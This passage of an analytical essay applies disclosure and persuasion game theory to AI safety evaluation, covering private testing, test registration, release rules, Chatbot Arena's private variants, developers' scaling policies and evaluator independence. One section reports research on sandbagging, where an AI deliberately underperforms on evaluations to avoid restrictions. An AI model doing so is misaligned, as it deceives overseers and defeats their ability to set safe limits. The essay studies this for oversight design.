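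A little uncertainty about how many tests the sender can run can be harmless to the sender, even when a belief is not credible. In an example with four actions, the best protocol leaves the receiver with a belief of either 1/4 or 1/2. The sender can run one private test with probability 2/3 and otherwise cannot test. It publishes only good results, which produce the belief of 1/2. When it publishes nothing, the receiver can't tell whether it was unable to test or is hiding a bad result, and the mix of these possibilities happens to produce a belief of exactly 1/4. The sender therefore loses nothing, but this no longer works if the receiver thinks many different numbers of tests are possible.

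### A plain choice between release and holding back

The beliefs in Cases A and B are all credible, because each report either leads to the decision the evaluator wants or leaves the deployer certain of the state. The evaluator can therefore still achieve the 87.5% release rate in Case A and the 50% holding rate in Case B, however many private tests the deployer suspects it of running.

They are attainable in some equilibrium, but they may not occur. If the deployer thinks any number of private tests might be possible, there is also an equilibrium in which the evaluator reveals everything. The deployer assumes the worst that the published evidence allows, because an evaluator with good news would have proved it. The evaluator in Case A then does best to use a perfect test, and the release rate is 70%. Dai and colleagues find that the usual ways of choosing between equilibria in disclosure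 games do not help much here, so the theory does not predict whether a suspicious deployer will accept a "clear" that falls short of proof.

### Evidence that the evaluator can withhold but not forge

Some economists argue that an evaluator with unforgeable evidence needs no commitment. In *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, Titova (2022) modifies the prosecutor and judge example by giving each defendant a degree of guilt between 0 and 1. The judge wants to convict defendants who are at least 0.7 guilty. The prosecutor knows the degree and can prove any true statement about it, however vague. He can get 60% of defendants convicted by proving "at least 0.4 guilty" whenever that is true, the same share as with commitment.

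The same approach works in Case A if danger is a matter of degree. Suppose a model's danger is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 and models above 0.7 are unsafe, so the risk is still 0.3. The evaluator proves "below 0.875" whenever it can. Of 1,000 models, this is true of 700 safe and 175 unsafe ones, and the deployer releases them all. The evaluator has no reason to deviate, since these 875 models are already released and it cannot prove the statement about the other 125. A real evaluator could attempt something similar by publishing only that a model failed a particular dangerous task.

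The argument fails with only two states, because the evaluator would have to clear some unsafe models and flag other, identical ones, and without commitment it would clear them all. Titova and Zhang (2025), in a later version under the same title, give the general conditions. At least one optimal protocol must always lead to the same decision in the same state, and in each state it must leave the evaluator at least as well off as proving that state would. Such a protocol always exists if the receiver has two actions and the state varies continuously. With a finite number of states, the evaluator can get close to the commitment payoff if each state is unlikely enough.

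With three or more actions, the second condition can fail. It fails in the staged release no matter how finely the evaluator grades danger, because the best protocol gives safe models only a limited release and the evaluator could prove them safe. Titova and Zhang's condition therefore reveals the same weakness as Dai and colleagues' condition. Titova also finds that the commitment outcome is only the sender's best equilibrium. In the sender's worst equilibrium, the judge convicts only the 30% of defendants she would convict if she knew everything.

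### Testing entirely in private

Titova's evaluator already knows the state, but the one Arieli and Stewart study has to learn it by testing and does not announce a first test. The deployer sees only the results the evaluator publishes and the designs of the tests that produced them. It does not observe the testing itself or how many tests were run. The evaluator can still reach its commitment payoff by repeating one test as often as it can and publishing the best result, provided the test is strict enough to offset the effect of picking the best result.

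Suppose that in Case A the evaluator can run its test either once or twice, with equal probability. Each run clears every safe model and 46% of unsafe ones. If the evaluator reports only the better result, it reports a "clear" for 58% of unsafe models, the same share as under full commitment. Taken at face value, a "clear" would imply a risk of 0.16. The deployer allows for the selection, puts the risk at 0.2 and releases the model. The arithmetic assumes that the runs err independently, which is doubtful for repeated runs of one benchmark on one model.

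If the evaluator kept the weaker test from the commitment solution and always ran it twice, 83% of unsafe models would pass at least once. A deployer that ignored the selective reporting would then release 948 models in 1,000, including 248 unsafe ones, and lose 0.29 on average.

The result also depends on the evaluator always being able to run at least one test. If there is a 10% chance that it cannot test at all, it may be silent simply because it has no result. The deployer must still hold the model back when the evaluator is silent, because otherwise every evaluator with a flag would stay silent. This holds back the untested models too, so the release rate in Case A falls from 87.5% to about 79%. A public first test, as in Dai and colleagues' model, prevents this loss because the deployer always sees at least one result.

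Arieli and Stewart's theorem implies that the evaluator can reach 1.2 on the staged release as well, which appears to contradict Dai and colleagues. The two results make different assumptions about what the deployer may believe when it sees something unexpected. Arieli and Stewart's main result allows any belief, so the deployer could respond to a surprise proof of safety by deciding that the model is unsafe. This threat would stop the evaluator from publishing such proofs. Dai and colleagues require the deployer to rule out any state that the evidence rules out, so a proof of safety always leads to a full release.

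In the November 2026 revision of their paper, Arieli and Stewart add a similar requirement. They find that, for an evaluator that cares only about the deployer's action, this makes their condition equivalent to Dai and colleagues' condition that beliefs be credible. They note that the requirement makes no difference if no test can rule out a state completely. That fairly describes AI testing, which never quite proves that a model is safe. A deployer could then attribute a surprisingly good result to hidden failures. But an evaluator would be unwise to rely on the deployer becoming more suspicious as the published evidence of safety gets stronger.

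These models also assume that anyone who sees a test's result also sees its design. *Covert learning and disclosure* (Escudé, 2026) shows what can happen otherwise. In its example, the good state has a prior probability of 1/4, and the sender gets 1 if the receiver's belief in that state reaches 0.4 and 3 if it reaches 0.8. With a public test, the sender would aim for 0.8 and get about 0.94 on average. If the sender can prove only that its own belief is at least 0.5, it secretly weakens the test until a pass raises the receiver's belief to exactly 0.5, and its average payoff falls to 0.5. If it can also certify beliefs of at least 0.9, it has a reason to run a stricter test, and its payoff rises to 0.83. A safety certificate with a minimum standard would similarly encourage an evaluator to find the weakest test that meets the standard.

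### What registering every test would add

If an evaluator has to register each test before running it, the deployer knows how many tests there were and which results are missing. This removes the uncertainty that undermines the commitment in Dai and colleagues' model. In the staged release, when a private test is possible half the time, registration raises the evaluator's best payoff from 1.05 to 1.2.

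Registration lowers the deployer's average payoff from 0.15 to 0, because the evaluator no longer has to announce a stricter test to overcome suspicion. It also removes the equilibrium in which the evaluator has to reveal everything. Registration makes the announced protocol believable, but an approval-leaning evaluator may still announce one that many unsafe models pass. A deployer that would otherwise take selected results at face value gains more from registration than one that is already suspicious.

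Evaluators could also bypass a register by running a test privately and registering it only if they expect a good result. An unregistered drug trial is hard to hide because it needs patients and clinics, but a private test of an AI model may need only computing time and access to the model. A developer that provides the access can still log the test.

### Missing results in clinical trials

Medicine has the longest experience with such registers. US law requires most clinical trials to report summary results within a year of their primary completion date. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) examined 4,209 trials that were due to report between March 2018 and September 2019. According to the science news site Scimex, 1,722 of them, or 41%, reported on time, and 1,523, or 36%, had still not reported by 16 September 2019. (Dai and colleagues, who cite the study, misprint the first number as 722.)

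These figures show weak compliance but do not show that sponsors were hiding bad results. About half the trials had sponsors outside industry, many of which presumably had no product to protect. Dai and colleagues also cite cases of alleged concealment or delay. Merck delayed data that linked its painkiller Vioxx to heart problems, and legal filings revealed that GSK had concealed trial evidence that its antidepressant Paxil could cause suicidal thoughts in teenagers.

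McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data* reports that an internal analysis by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that nearly 30% of the trials probably subject to the rule still had no results on file. On 30 March 2026 the agency sent reminders about more than 3,000 trials to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, according to Clinical Trials Arena. The FDA can seek fines, but commentators quoted in RAPS's *FDA nudges sponsors researchers to publish trial results* say that it has not enforced the rule much in the past.

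A register at least lets outsiders count the missing results. But a missing result is strong evidence of bad news only if sponsors with good news almost always report it. When about a third of results are missing, partly through neglect, doctors cannot conclude much from any one missing result.

### Private variants on a public leaderboard

The closest evidence from AI concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous chatbots' answers. The votes produce a public ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that the site let a small group of developers test several versions of a model in private and submit only the score of the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most, and Meta tested 27 private variants before it released Llama 4. In the study's simulations, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. Experiments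 on the live site also showed gains, even when the variants were identical or nearly so.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" comes from researchers who had a stake in the rankings. In a passage Willison quotes, they explain that they had submitted their own model, Aya Expanse, and learned about the private testing after complaining that the site showed it to voters too rarely.

LMArena, the site's operator, rejected the criticism in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that any developer can submit as many private variants as capacity allows, and that large companies submit more because they build more. It added that the identical models in the experiment scored 1069 and 1054, a difference within the margin of error. The Decoder also quotes the operators as saying that it is a good thing if such testing helps developers match people's preferences.

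A developer that picks its best score benefits from noise, so the point about the margin of error does not resolve the problem. If ten identical variants each have a margin of 20 points either way, the best of the ten will score about 16 points too high on average. That is far less than the simulated gain of 100 points, so most of the gain must come from real differences between variants. Choosing a variant that people really prefer is misleading only if the developer then releases a different one.

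Something like that happened with Llama 4. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, an experimental version took second place on LMArena's leaderboard. Meta had labelled it experimental, but many users assumed it was the public model, which gave plainer and shorter answers. LMArena said the variant appeared to have been optimised for human approval, and changed its policies.

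Arena's current rules, in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), address some of these problems. Developers that list a model just before its release must confirm in writing that it is identical to the one they will release. The score of a model tested anonymously stays marked as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version. These new votes remove the advantage of a lucky score because they come after the developer has chosen which variant to release. Once a test of a public model begins, nobody can stop it, and the site publishes the result. However, developers may still test several unreleased variants, see the results in private and withdraw any of them, and they do not have to publish how many they tried.

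## The case that the deployer should bind itself instead

The deployer gets nothing in Case A because the evaluator moves first and the deployer's threat to refuse a "clear" is not credible. That changes if the deployer can publish a binding release rule before the evaluator designs its protocol, because the protocol has to meet the rule.

### A release rule in Case A

Suppose the deployer promises to release a model only if the probability of "unsafe" after the report is at most 0.1. The protocol that clears 7/12 of unsafe models would now produce no releases at all. The evaluator can still clear all 700 safe models in 1,000, but the number of unsafe ones it adds, *x*, has to satisfy

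*x* / (700 + *x*) ≤ 0.1, or *x* ≤ 77.8.

That is 7/27 of the 300 unsafe models. The release rate falls from 87.5% to 77.8%, and the deployer's average payoff rises from 0 to about 0.39. The deployer's own threshold is still 0.2. The deployer gains by promising to turn down releases it would otherwise accept, which forces the evaluator to offer a better test.

If the evaluator can choose any level of accuracy for its test, a stricter rule is always better for this deployer. The last column of the table shows what happens if the best available test never flags a safe model but misses a fifth of the unsafe ones.

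| Highest risk the rule accepts | Unsafe models cleared, any test possible | Models released, any test possible | Deployer's payoff, any test possible | Deployer's payoff, best test misses 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 58% | 87.5% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 26% | 77.8% | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| 0.079 | 20% | 76% | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 0.05 | 12% | 73.7% | 0.55 | 0 |
| 0 | 0% | 70% | 0.70 | 0 |

With that test, 60 of the 760 cleared models are unsafe, a risk of 0.079, and no protocol can reduce that risk. A risk limit of 0.05 therefore blocks every release, including the 700 safe models.

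The deployer would do best to demand exactly the accuracy that the best available test can achieve, but it may not know what that is. Suppose the best test is equally likely to miss 10% or 30% of unsafe models. If the deployer demands a miss rate of at most 10%, it earns 0.58 half of the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 0.29. It does better by allowing a miss rate of 30%, which earns it 0.34 either way, because an evaluator with the more accurate test would weaken it to match.

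In Case B, where the evaluator leans towards caution, the deployer needs the opposite promise. It could announce that it will release any model with a risk below 0.4. Out of 1,000 models, the evaluator could then flag only 150 safe ones along with the 100 unsafe ones, and the deployer's payoff would rise from 0.5 to 0.75. But the deployer would have to commit to releasing a model it thought was 30% likely to be unsafe, and it is hard to imagine a company publishing such a rule.

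### When the model can hide what it can do

AI companies already publish policies that look like release rules. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) describes them as public commitments that turn evaluation scores into deployment permissions. In the paper's model, the evaluator is trusted, but the AI under test may distort the result by underperforming on purpose (*sandbagging*). The AI can hide a capability but cannot fake one it lacks.

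In their main example, the AI chooses a number, such as how much money to spend. The right choice is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the AI knows what it is. The deployer wants the right choice, while the AI wants to overshoot it by some bias *b*. The AI also has a capability *c*, the highest number it can choose. The deployer can only cap the choice. If the deployer knew the AI's bias and capability, it would set the cap at 1 − *b*, or at *c* if that is lower. Since it knows neither, it has to make the cap depend on the evaluation score. If a lower score brought a looser cap, a capable AI would underperform to get it, so the cap can never fall as the score rises.

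Whether evaluation helps then depends on how bias changes with capability. Suppose bias falls from 0.3 in an AI with capability 0.5 to 0.1 in one with capability 1. The ideal cap rises from 0.5 to 0.9, so no AI gains from sandbagging, and the deployer does as well as if it knew everything about the AI. Now suppose bias rises from 0.1 to 0.3 over the same range. The ideal cap for the most capable AI is 0.7, but an AI with capability 0.78 would get a cap of 0.78, so the most capable one would imitate it to get the higher cap. Bergemann and colleagues prove that the deployer can do no better in this case than to set one cap for every AI, so evaluating them first does not help. If capabilities are spread evenly over this range, the best common cap is about 0.75.

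This is awkward for the companies' policies, which require stricter safeguards as measured capability rises. Requiring more safeguards makes sense if more capable models are more dangerous, but it also rewards low scores. Bergemann and colleagues cite experiments in which models underperformed after learning that a high score would trigger restrictions. An evaluator that leans toward approval also benefits from a low score, and it can get one by trying less hard to draw out the dangerous capability. A release rule based on scores therefore has to specify how hard the evaluator must try.

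### Limiting what the deployer sees

A deployer that cannot bind its decisions may still be able to limit its own information. *Bayesian Elicitation* (Whitmeyer, 2020) gives the example of an executive who wants to close a branch of the firm if it is not viable. The branch is viable with probability 2/3. The branch manager knows whether it is viable and must decide whether to buy new equipment, which makes sense only if it is. Keeping the branch open is worth 2 to the manager, and making the right investment is worth 1.

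If the executive sees the investment decision, the manager of a failing branch invests too, to avoid closure. The executive then learns nothing from the decision, so keeps every branch open and is right 2/3 of the time. Suppose instead that a neutral middle manager sees the decision and reports to the executive. The middle manager always reports "fine" after an investment. Without one, the middle manager reports "fine" half of the time and "bad" the other half. The manager of a failing branch now gets 2 on average whether or not they invest, so is willing not to. The executive closes half of the failing branches and is right 5/6 of the time.

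Whitmeyer proves that a receiver with two actions can do as well with such a filter as with a binding rule that maps each message to an action. The executive also has no reason to depart from the plan, because the intended action is the best one given each filtered report.

A similar filter works in Case A if the evaluator has made no commitment but cares somewhat about accuracy. Suppose it knows whether the model is safe, values release at 2 and values a true report at 1. Without a filter, it would call every model safe if the deployer always released after a "safe" report, and would be honest if the deployer never did. In the only stable outcome, the evaluator calls 7/12 of unsafe models safe, the deployer releases half of the models reported as safe, and the deployer's average payoff is 0. With the filter, an intermediary turns half of the "safe" reports into "release" and all other reports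 into "hold back". When the model is unsafe, the evaluator then gets 1 for telling the truth and an average of 1 for lying, so it loses nothing by being honest. The deployer releases 350 of every 1,000 models, all of them safe, for an average payoff of 0.35.

A filter doesn't help if the evaluator cares only about release, because the evaluator will always send whichever message is more likely to lead to release. A filter also works only if the deployer cannot look at the original report, which is itself a commitment. A developer that used a filter would lose the details it needs to fix problems. OpenAI could repair the GPT-6.2 Astra variant because SecureBio told it what had gone wrong. A filter is better suited to hospitals or banks, which choose whether to adopt a model but cannot change it.

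### Fixed rules and human discretion

Even a rule the deployer always keeps can fail if it relies on claims nobody can check. *Adversarial Elicitation* (Iakovlev, 2026) illustrates how a fixed rule works with the example of an auditor who scores a bank from 0 to 1. The auditor wants sound banks to score high and weak ones to score low. The bank knows whether it is sound or weak, prefers a higher score and dislikes risk.

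Suppose 40% of banks are sound. With no information, the auditor scores every bank 0 and gets a payoff of 0.6. The best fixed rule gives a bank that calls itself sound a full score with probability 1/3 and a zero otherwise, and gives a bank that calls itself weak a score of 1/9 for certain. The bank finds these offers equally attractive, so it has no reason either to lie or to be honest. If it is honest, the auditor's payoff rises to 0.67. If it chooses its report by tossing a coin, the auditor gets only 0.56, which is less than it would get by ignoring the bank.

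Iakovlev shows that this weakness is general. A decision-maker that fully commits to a rule cannot guarantee itself more than it would get with no communication, but one that partially commits can. If a person sometimes sets the rule aside and decides on the merits, reports affect that person's beliefs, and a suitable rule can make uninformative reports unattractive to the informed party. In the design with the best guarantee, the rule still decides most cases. The guarantee excludes the case where the informed party always sends the same report, which no mechanism of this kind can prevent.

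The Case A evaluator does not create this problem if its protocol is binding, because it strictly prefers meeting the release rule to missing it. Iakovlev's result is more relevant to a deployer that relies on a vendor's unverifiable account of its own safeguards.

### The temptation to break the rule

Suppose the deployer has announced the 0.1 rule, and a report leaves the risk at 0.15. Releasing the model is now worth 1 − 5 × 0.15 = 0.25 to the deployer, and obeying the rule is worth 0, so a deployer free to reconsider will release it. An evaluator certain of this will ignore the rule and aim for 0.2 again, and the deployer's average payoff will return to 0.

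However, the evaluator can be better off complying even if it thinks the deployer will probably break the rule. If it aims for 0.1, it gets a release rate of 77.8% whether or not the deployer would keep the rule. If it aims for 0.2, it gets 87.5% if the deployer breaks the rule and nothing otherwise. Complying is therefore better as long as the deployer has more than a one in nine chance of keeping its word. If the rule demands a perfect test, complying gives a release rate of only 70%, but the chance still only has to be more than one in five. In Case A, the evaluator needs a credibility of at least 5/12 for the deployer to act on its reports.

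This works only if the evaluator can meet the rule. If the best available test leaves a risk of 0.15, the evaluator can only submit that result, and the deployer has to give up 0.25 each time to keep its commitment.

Competition makes this harder, because a company may want everyone to slow down but be unwilling to do so alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma in its title. Suppose the deployer loses 0.5 to its rivals each time it holds a model back. Its threshold then rises from 0.2 to 0.3, and its gain from breaking the rule at a risk of 0.15 rises from 0.25 to 0.75.

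### How developers' own rules have fared

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, was a rule of this kind, though the developer was also the deployer. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, removed that unilateral commitment.

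In its explanation, Anthropic (2026) says that the capability levels were far more ambiguous than it had expected, and that the science of evaluation could not settle whether a model had reached them. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. Longer studies finished only after more powerful models were available. Anthropic also cites slow government action, a political climate that opposes regulation, and safeguards that might be impossible for one company to achieve. Its example is a security standard against the most capable state hackers, which a RAND report calls "currently not possible".

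Competition played a part too. Semafor quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". It also quotes a board member who preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many close observers believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises by AI companies worthless.

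That conclusion goes too far, since the old policy did affect Anthropic's behavior. When Anthropic was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the stricter safeguards anyway, and it has used its third level of safeguards for relevant models since May 2025. But it could do this alone without too much difficulty. It withdrew the promise to pause, and did so before reaching the levels where keeping that promise might have been much harder. An evaluator deciding how demanding a test to design would have learned that the rule was least reliable for the highest-stakes decisions.

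The new policy replaces some hard commitments with public goals that Anthropic calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and with regular risk reports that outside experts must review in certain circumstances. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further versions between April and July, for a total of nine in less than three years. A revision can tighten a rule as well as loosen it, but if a company can rewrite its rule at any time, the rule binds it only until the next version.

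Anthropic has nevertheless slowed down since. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes chief executive Dario Amodei as saying that the company delayed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. No incident prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) adds that Anthropic has paused model launches and will try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving later ones.

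These restraints are real, but they came from decisions made at the time. After earlier pauses in the industry, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that companies needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not just ad hoc decisions to slow down. Unpredictable caution can still influence an evaluator, which may design a stricter test if it is unsure how much risk the deployer will accept. But the six-week delay concerned training, so it is weak evidence of what test result would stop a release.

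OpenAI has kept its capability thresholds. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported early evidence that the company's Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that it did, making Astra the company's first model to reach that level. OpenAI's rules called for stronger safeguards at this level, and the company later released the model. Such a rule leaves room for judgement about whether the safeguards are good enough.

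In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally, the documentation would be a *safety case*, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, though OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star". According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model could move from research to use by staff, and again before release.

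A mandatory review means someone has to examine the evidence, and a written argument is easier to criticise than an unexplained decision. But OpenAI still judges whether the argument is good enough after seeing the results. In the terms of Case A, an evaluator would expect reviewers to accept any risk up to the company's true threshold, unless the company had fixed a stricter standard beforehand.

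### A rule fixed by law

A law can make breaking the rule unprofitable. Release is worth almost 0.5 to the Case A deployer at a risk just above 0.1, and less at higher risks, so a guaranteed penalty of 0.5 would remove any gain from breaking the 0.1 rule. If the regulator caught only half of all violations, the penalty would have to be 1. A law that binds every competitor also reduces what a company loses by holding back, and legislators can consider harms to people whom the deployer ignores.

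Most rules governments have enacted so far are weaker than this. As Anthropic notes, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the codes of practice under the EU's AI Act have started to require developers to create and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. Publishing a framework makes it harder for a developer to change its policy quietly, but a developer that writes its own framework can still choose a lenient threshold.

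*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes going further, with a system modelled on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. A developer could not legally release a frontier model without a regulator's approval. During training, the regulator would set specific requirements for release, and the developer would plan an experiment to meet each one. The experiments would run after training, so the standard would be set before anyone saw the results.

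By the proposal's own account, companies might use unapproved models internally, and it would be a major challenge to create the complete list of requirements and the reliable experiments that regulators would need to test them. If the law required more certainty than the best experiment could provide, it would block safe models along with unsafe ones, and a legislature might take longer than a company to correct the mistake.

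Both developers now want governments to act. Lotz reports that Amodei wants federal law to require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and to set a minimum that states can exceed. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for governments to change companies' incentives and for the companies to act collectively. These positions fit the prisoner's dilemma, in which a company can sensibly support a rule for everyone that it would not follow alone.

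A legal limit on risk protects the deployer only against an evaluator that leans towards approval. In Case B, a ban on releasing any model with a risk above 0.15 would let the caution-leaning evaluator block two thirds of all models instead of half. Out of every 1,000 models, it could flag about 567 safe ones along with the 100 unsafe ones, and the deployer would have to hold them all back. The deployer's average payoff would fall to 0.33, compared with 0.5 without a report.

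## Are third-party AI auditors bound to their protocols?

The evaluator in Case A needs a credibility of at least 5/12 to keep its influence, and the evaluator in Case B needs at least 5/9. Nobody has measured the credibility of a real AI evaluator. But a laboratory experiment shows how people report when software holds them to a promise, and a field experiment in India shows how professional auditors report when their clients choose and pay them. The contracts and access terms of AI evaluators give some idea of which group these evaluators resemble.

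### A promise enforced by software

*Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2021) tested the theory on 384 undergraduates at New York University. Each round began with a random draw from an urn of one red and two blue balls. The receiver earned $2 for guessing the colour correctly, and the sender earned $2 whenever the receiver guessed red. Without further information the receiver should guess blue, so the sender was like an evaluator who favours approval, facing a deployer who would otherwise hold the model back.

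Before learning the colour, the sender chose how often to send each message for each colour, and the receiver saw these settings. The sender then learned the colour and could secretly change the settings for it. The message followed the original settings with a probability that both players knew, and otherwise followed the revised ones. The experimenters set this probability, the sender's credibility, at 20%, 80% or 100%, and gave the sender no chance to revise at 100%. The sender could lie about the colour in half of the treatments, and could only tell the truth or withhold it in the other half. Each student played 25 rounds under one set of rules, with randomly changing partners, and the analysis uses the last ten.

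At a credibility of 80%, a sender who can lie should promise to call 3/8 of the blue balls red, and then call every blue ball red when given the chance to revise. Overall, the sender calls 0.8 × 3/8 + 0.2 = 1/2 of the blue balls red, the same share as with full commitment. Fréchette and colleagues measured how informative the senders' settings were by the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess of a perfectly rational receiver. A correlation of 0 means the messages are worthless, and 1 means they fully reveal the ball's colour.

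| Credibility of 80% | Sender can lie | Sender can only withhold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original settings, theory | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Original settings, observed | 0.43 | 0.83 |
| Revised settings, theory | 0 | 1 |
| Revised settings, observed | 0.02 | 0.99 |

After seeing the ball, the senders who could lie made their messages almost worthless. The senders who could not lie revealed more after seeing it, because those with a red ball wanted to prove they had one. As the theory predicts, higher credibility led senders who could lie to convey more information and those who could not to convey less.

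With full commitment, senders should convey the same amount of information whether or not they can lie, but those who could not lie conveyed more. Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of this gap to "commitment blind" senders, who choose their commitments as if they were not binding. These senders promise nothing useful when they can lie and reveal everything when they can't. An AI evaluator might make the same mistake, so a deployer has some reason to insist on results that are hard to falsify, such as full transcripts of the test runs, even from an evaluator whose promise it trusts.

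The experiment can't show whether AI evaluators are able to commit to their protocols. In the laboratory, software enforced the promise and both players knew exactly how reliable it was, whereas a deployer has to guess. The students also learned the true colour after every round, and deployers seldom get such feedback.

### Auditors whose clients choose and pay them

The Indian state of Gujarat requires its more polluting factories to hire a private auditor, who measures their emissions and reports to the state regulator. Under the usual system, each factory chose its auditor and paid the fee. The auditors had a protocol that fixed in advance what they had to measure and the limits that applied. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that the protocol did little to keep auditors honest. Many reported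 readings were just below the limit, although the true emissions were typically higher.

For particulate matter, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, while independent measurements put the share at 59%. Auditors therefore cleared 93 of every 100 plants, and even if all 7 they flagged were real violators, 52 of those 93, or 56%, were over the limit. At best, a clean report lowered the probability of a violation from 59% to 56%. A regulator who understood this would have ignored clean reports, as the theory of cheap talk predicts.

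The researchers and the regulator then tried a different system for two years at about half of 473 eligible plants, chosen at random. The regulator randomly assigned auditors to these plants and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and independent engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a false pass. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and became more honest only under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring better people. The plants under the new system also cut their emissions by about 0.2 standard deviations.

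The experiment tested the reforms together, so it does not show which one mattered most. Some of them would be hard to copy for AI. An engineer can measure the same chimney again, but nobody can directly measure whether a model would help someone cause a catastrophe. A second evaluator could at least repeat the first one's benchmark runs if the developer kept the same version of the model available.

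Gujarat also had hundreds of plants to sample. Suppose someone repeated one AI evaluation in five and always noticed an altered report. An evaluator that published six reports a year and altered them all would still have a 26% chance of getting through the year undetected. Altering reports would be unprofitable only if the evaluator lost at least four times as much from each discovery as it gained from each undetected alteration.

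### Who chooses the tests and who knows them beforehand

AI evaluators usually choose their own methods, as SecureBio did for GPT-6.2 Astra, but their own tests may be a small part of their evidence. METR (2026) based its preliminary assessment of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly on background knowledge of earlier models and on material from Anthropic. That material included scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. METR added a few tests of its own, including an open-ended research task and a restricted version of a competition to train a small language model faster. A developer that supplies most of the scores has some influence over the result, even when the evaluator alone decides how to interpret them.

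Evaluators are less likely to publish a full protocol in advance, and they have good reason, because a developer that knows the exact questions can train a model to pass them. In February 2024, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), then called the AI Safety Institute, said it kept the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation. AISI and its US counterpart did publish a detailed account of their joint tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024, about four weeks after Anthropic released the model. By then they had seen the results, so readers could not check whether the institutes had fixed every choice beforehand.

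An evaluator could in principle keep its protocol secret and still commit to it, by depositing a sealed copy with a trusted third party before testing and opening it afterwards. A developer that also makes the release decision may learn about the protocol while arranging the test, but a hospital or bank deciding whether to adopt the model usually has only the published report.

It may also be too early to fix a protocol for some risks. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control, and that companies rarely make standardised claims that an outsider could verify or refute. Cotra works at METR but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. An evaluator that has to decide what the evidence means as it goes along can commit to a procedure for gathering evidence, but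 not to a rule for what to report after each result. A fixed, public protocol is therefore the requirement that AI evaluators most clearly fail to meet.

### Access and the right to edit

Evaluators can't test a model before release unless the developer lets them, and the developer also sets the schedule. It often has rights over the published text as well. METR discloses these rights, which have varied considerably:

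| METR's work | Evidence METR used | Developer's rights over the text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | The model, its reasoning traces and OpenAI's answers to a checklist | OpenAI reviewed and approved the text, with some redactions |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Mostly information from Anthropic, plus 10 business days of model access | Anthropic could review and edit the summary, and METR signed off on the final text |
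| Review of Anthropic's misalignment report, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report alone | Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part |
| Assessment of Anthropic's research speed, November 2026 | Eleven weeks of access to internal data and staff | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had done so |

A developer can have a right to edit a report without changing its conclusions. For GPT-5, METR staff member Lucas Sato listed the redactions, which covered details of the checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. Sato wrote that none of them affected METR's conclusions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, report that Anthropic made no redactions, and that they made minor changes in response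 to its feedback but changed none of their conclusions during its review.

A veto is more worrying than a redaction because readers may never learn that it happened. They see only the reviews that the developer allowed, so they can't tell how many it blocked. A suspected private test poses the same problem, except that here the developer hides the result.

In the theory, who alters a report makes no difference to the deployer. But a developer that wants to release its model would presumably only remove or soften bad news, so a reassuring report that the developer could edit deserves less trust than an alarming one. METR's criticisms of Anthropic are more credible because Anthropic had the chance to object to them.

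The terms have recently improved. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started receiving access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish its risk assessment results. Jurkovic and colleagues, who had agreed to their review under the older terms, expected different terms in future. Anthropic also set out criteria for evaluators, including holding no equity in the company they evaluate. But it is still the company that offers the terms, and it can presumably offer different ones next time.

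### Who pays, and the dispute over FrontierMath

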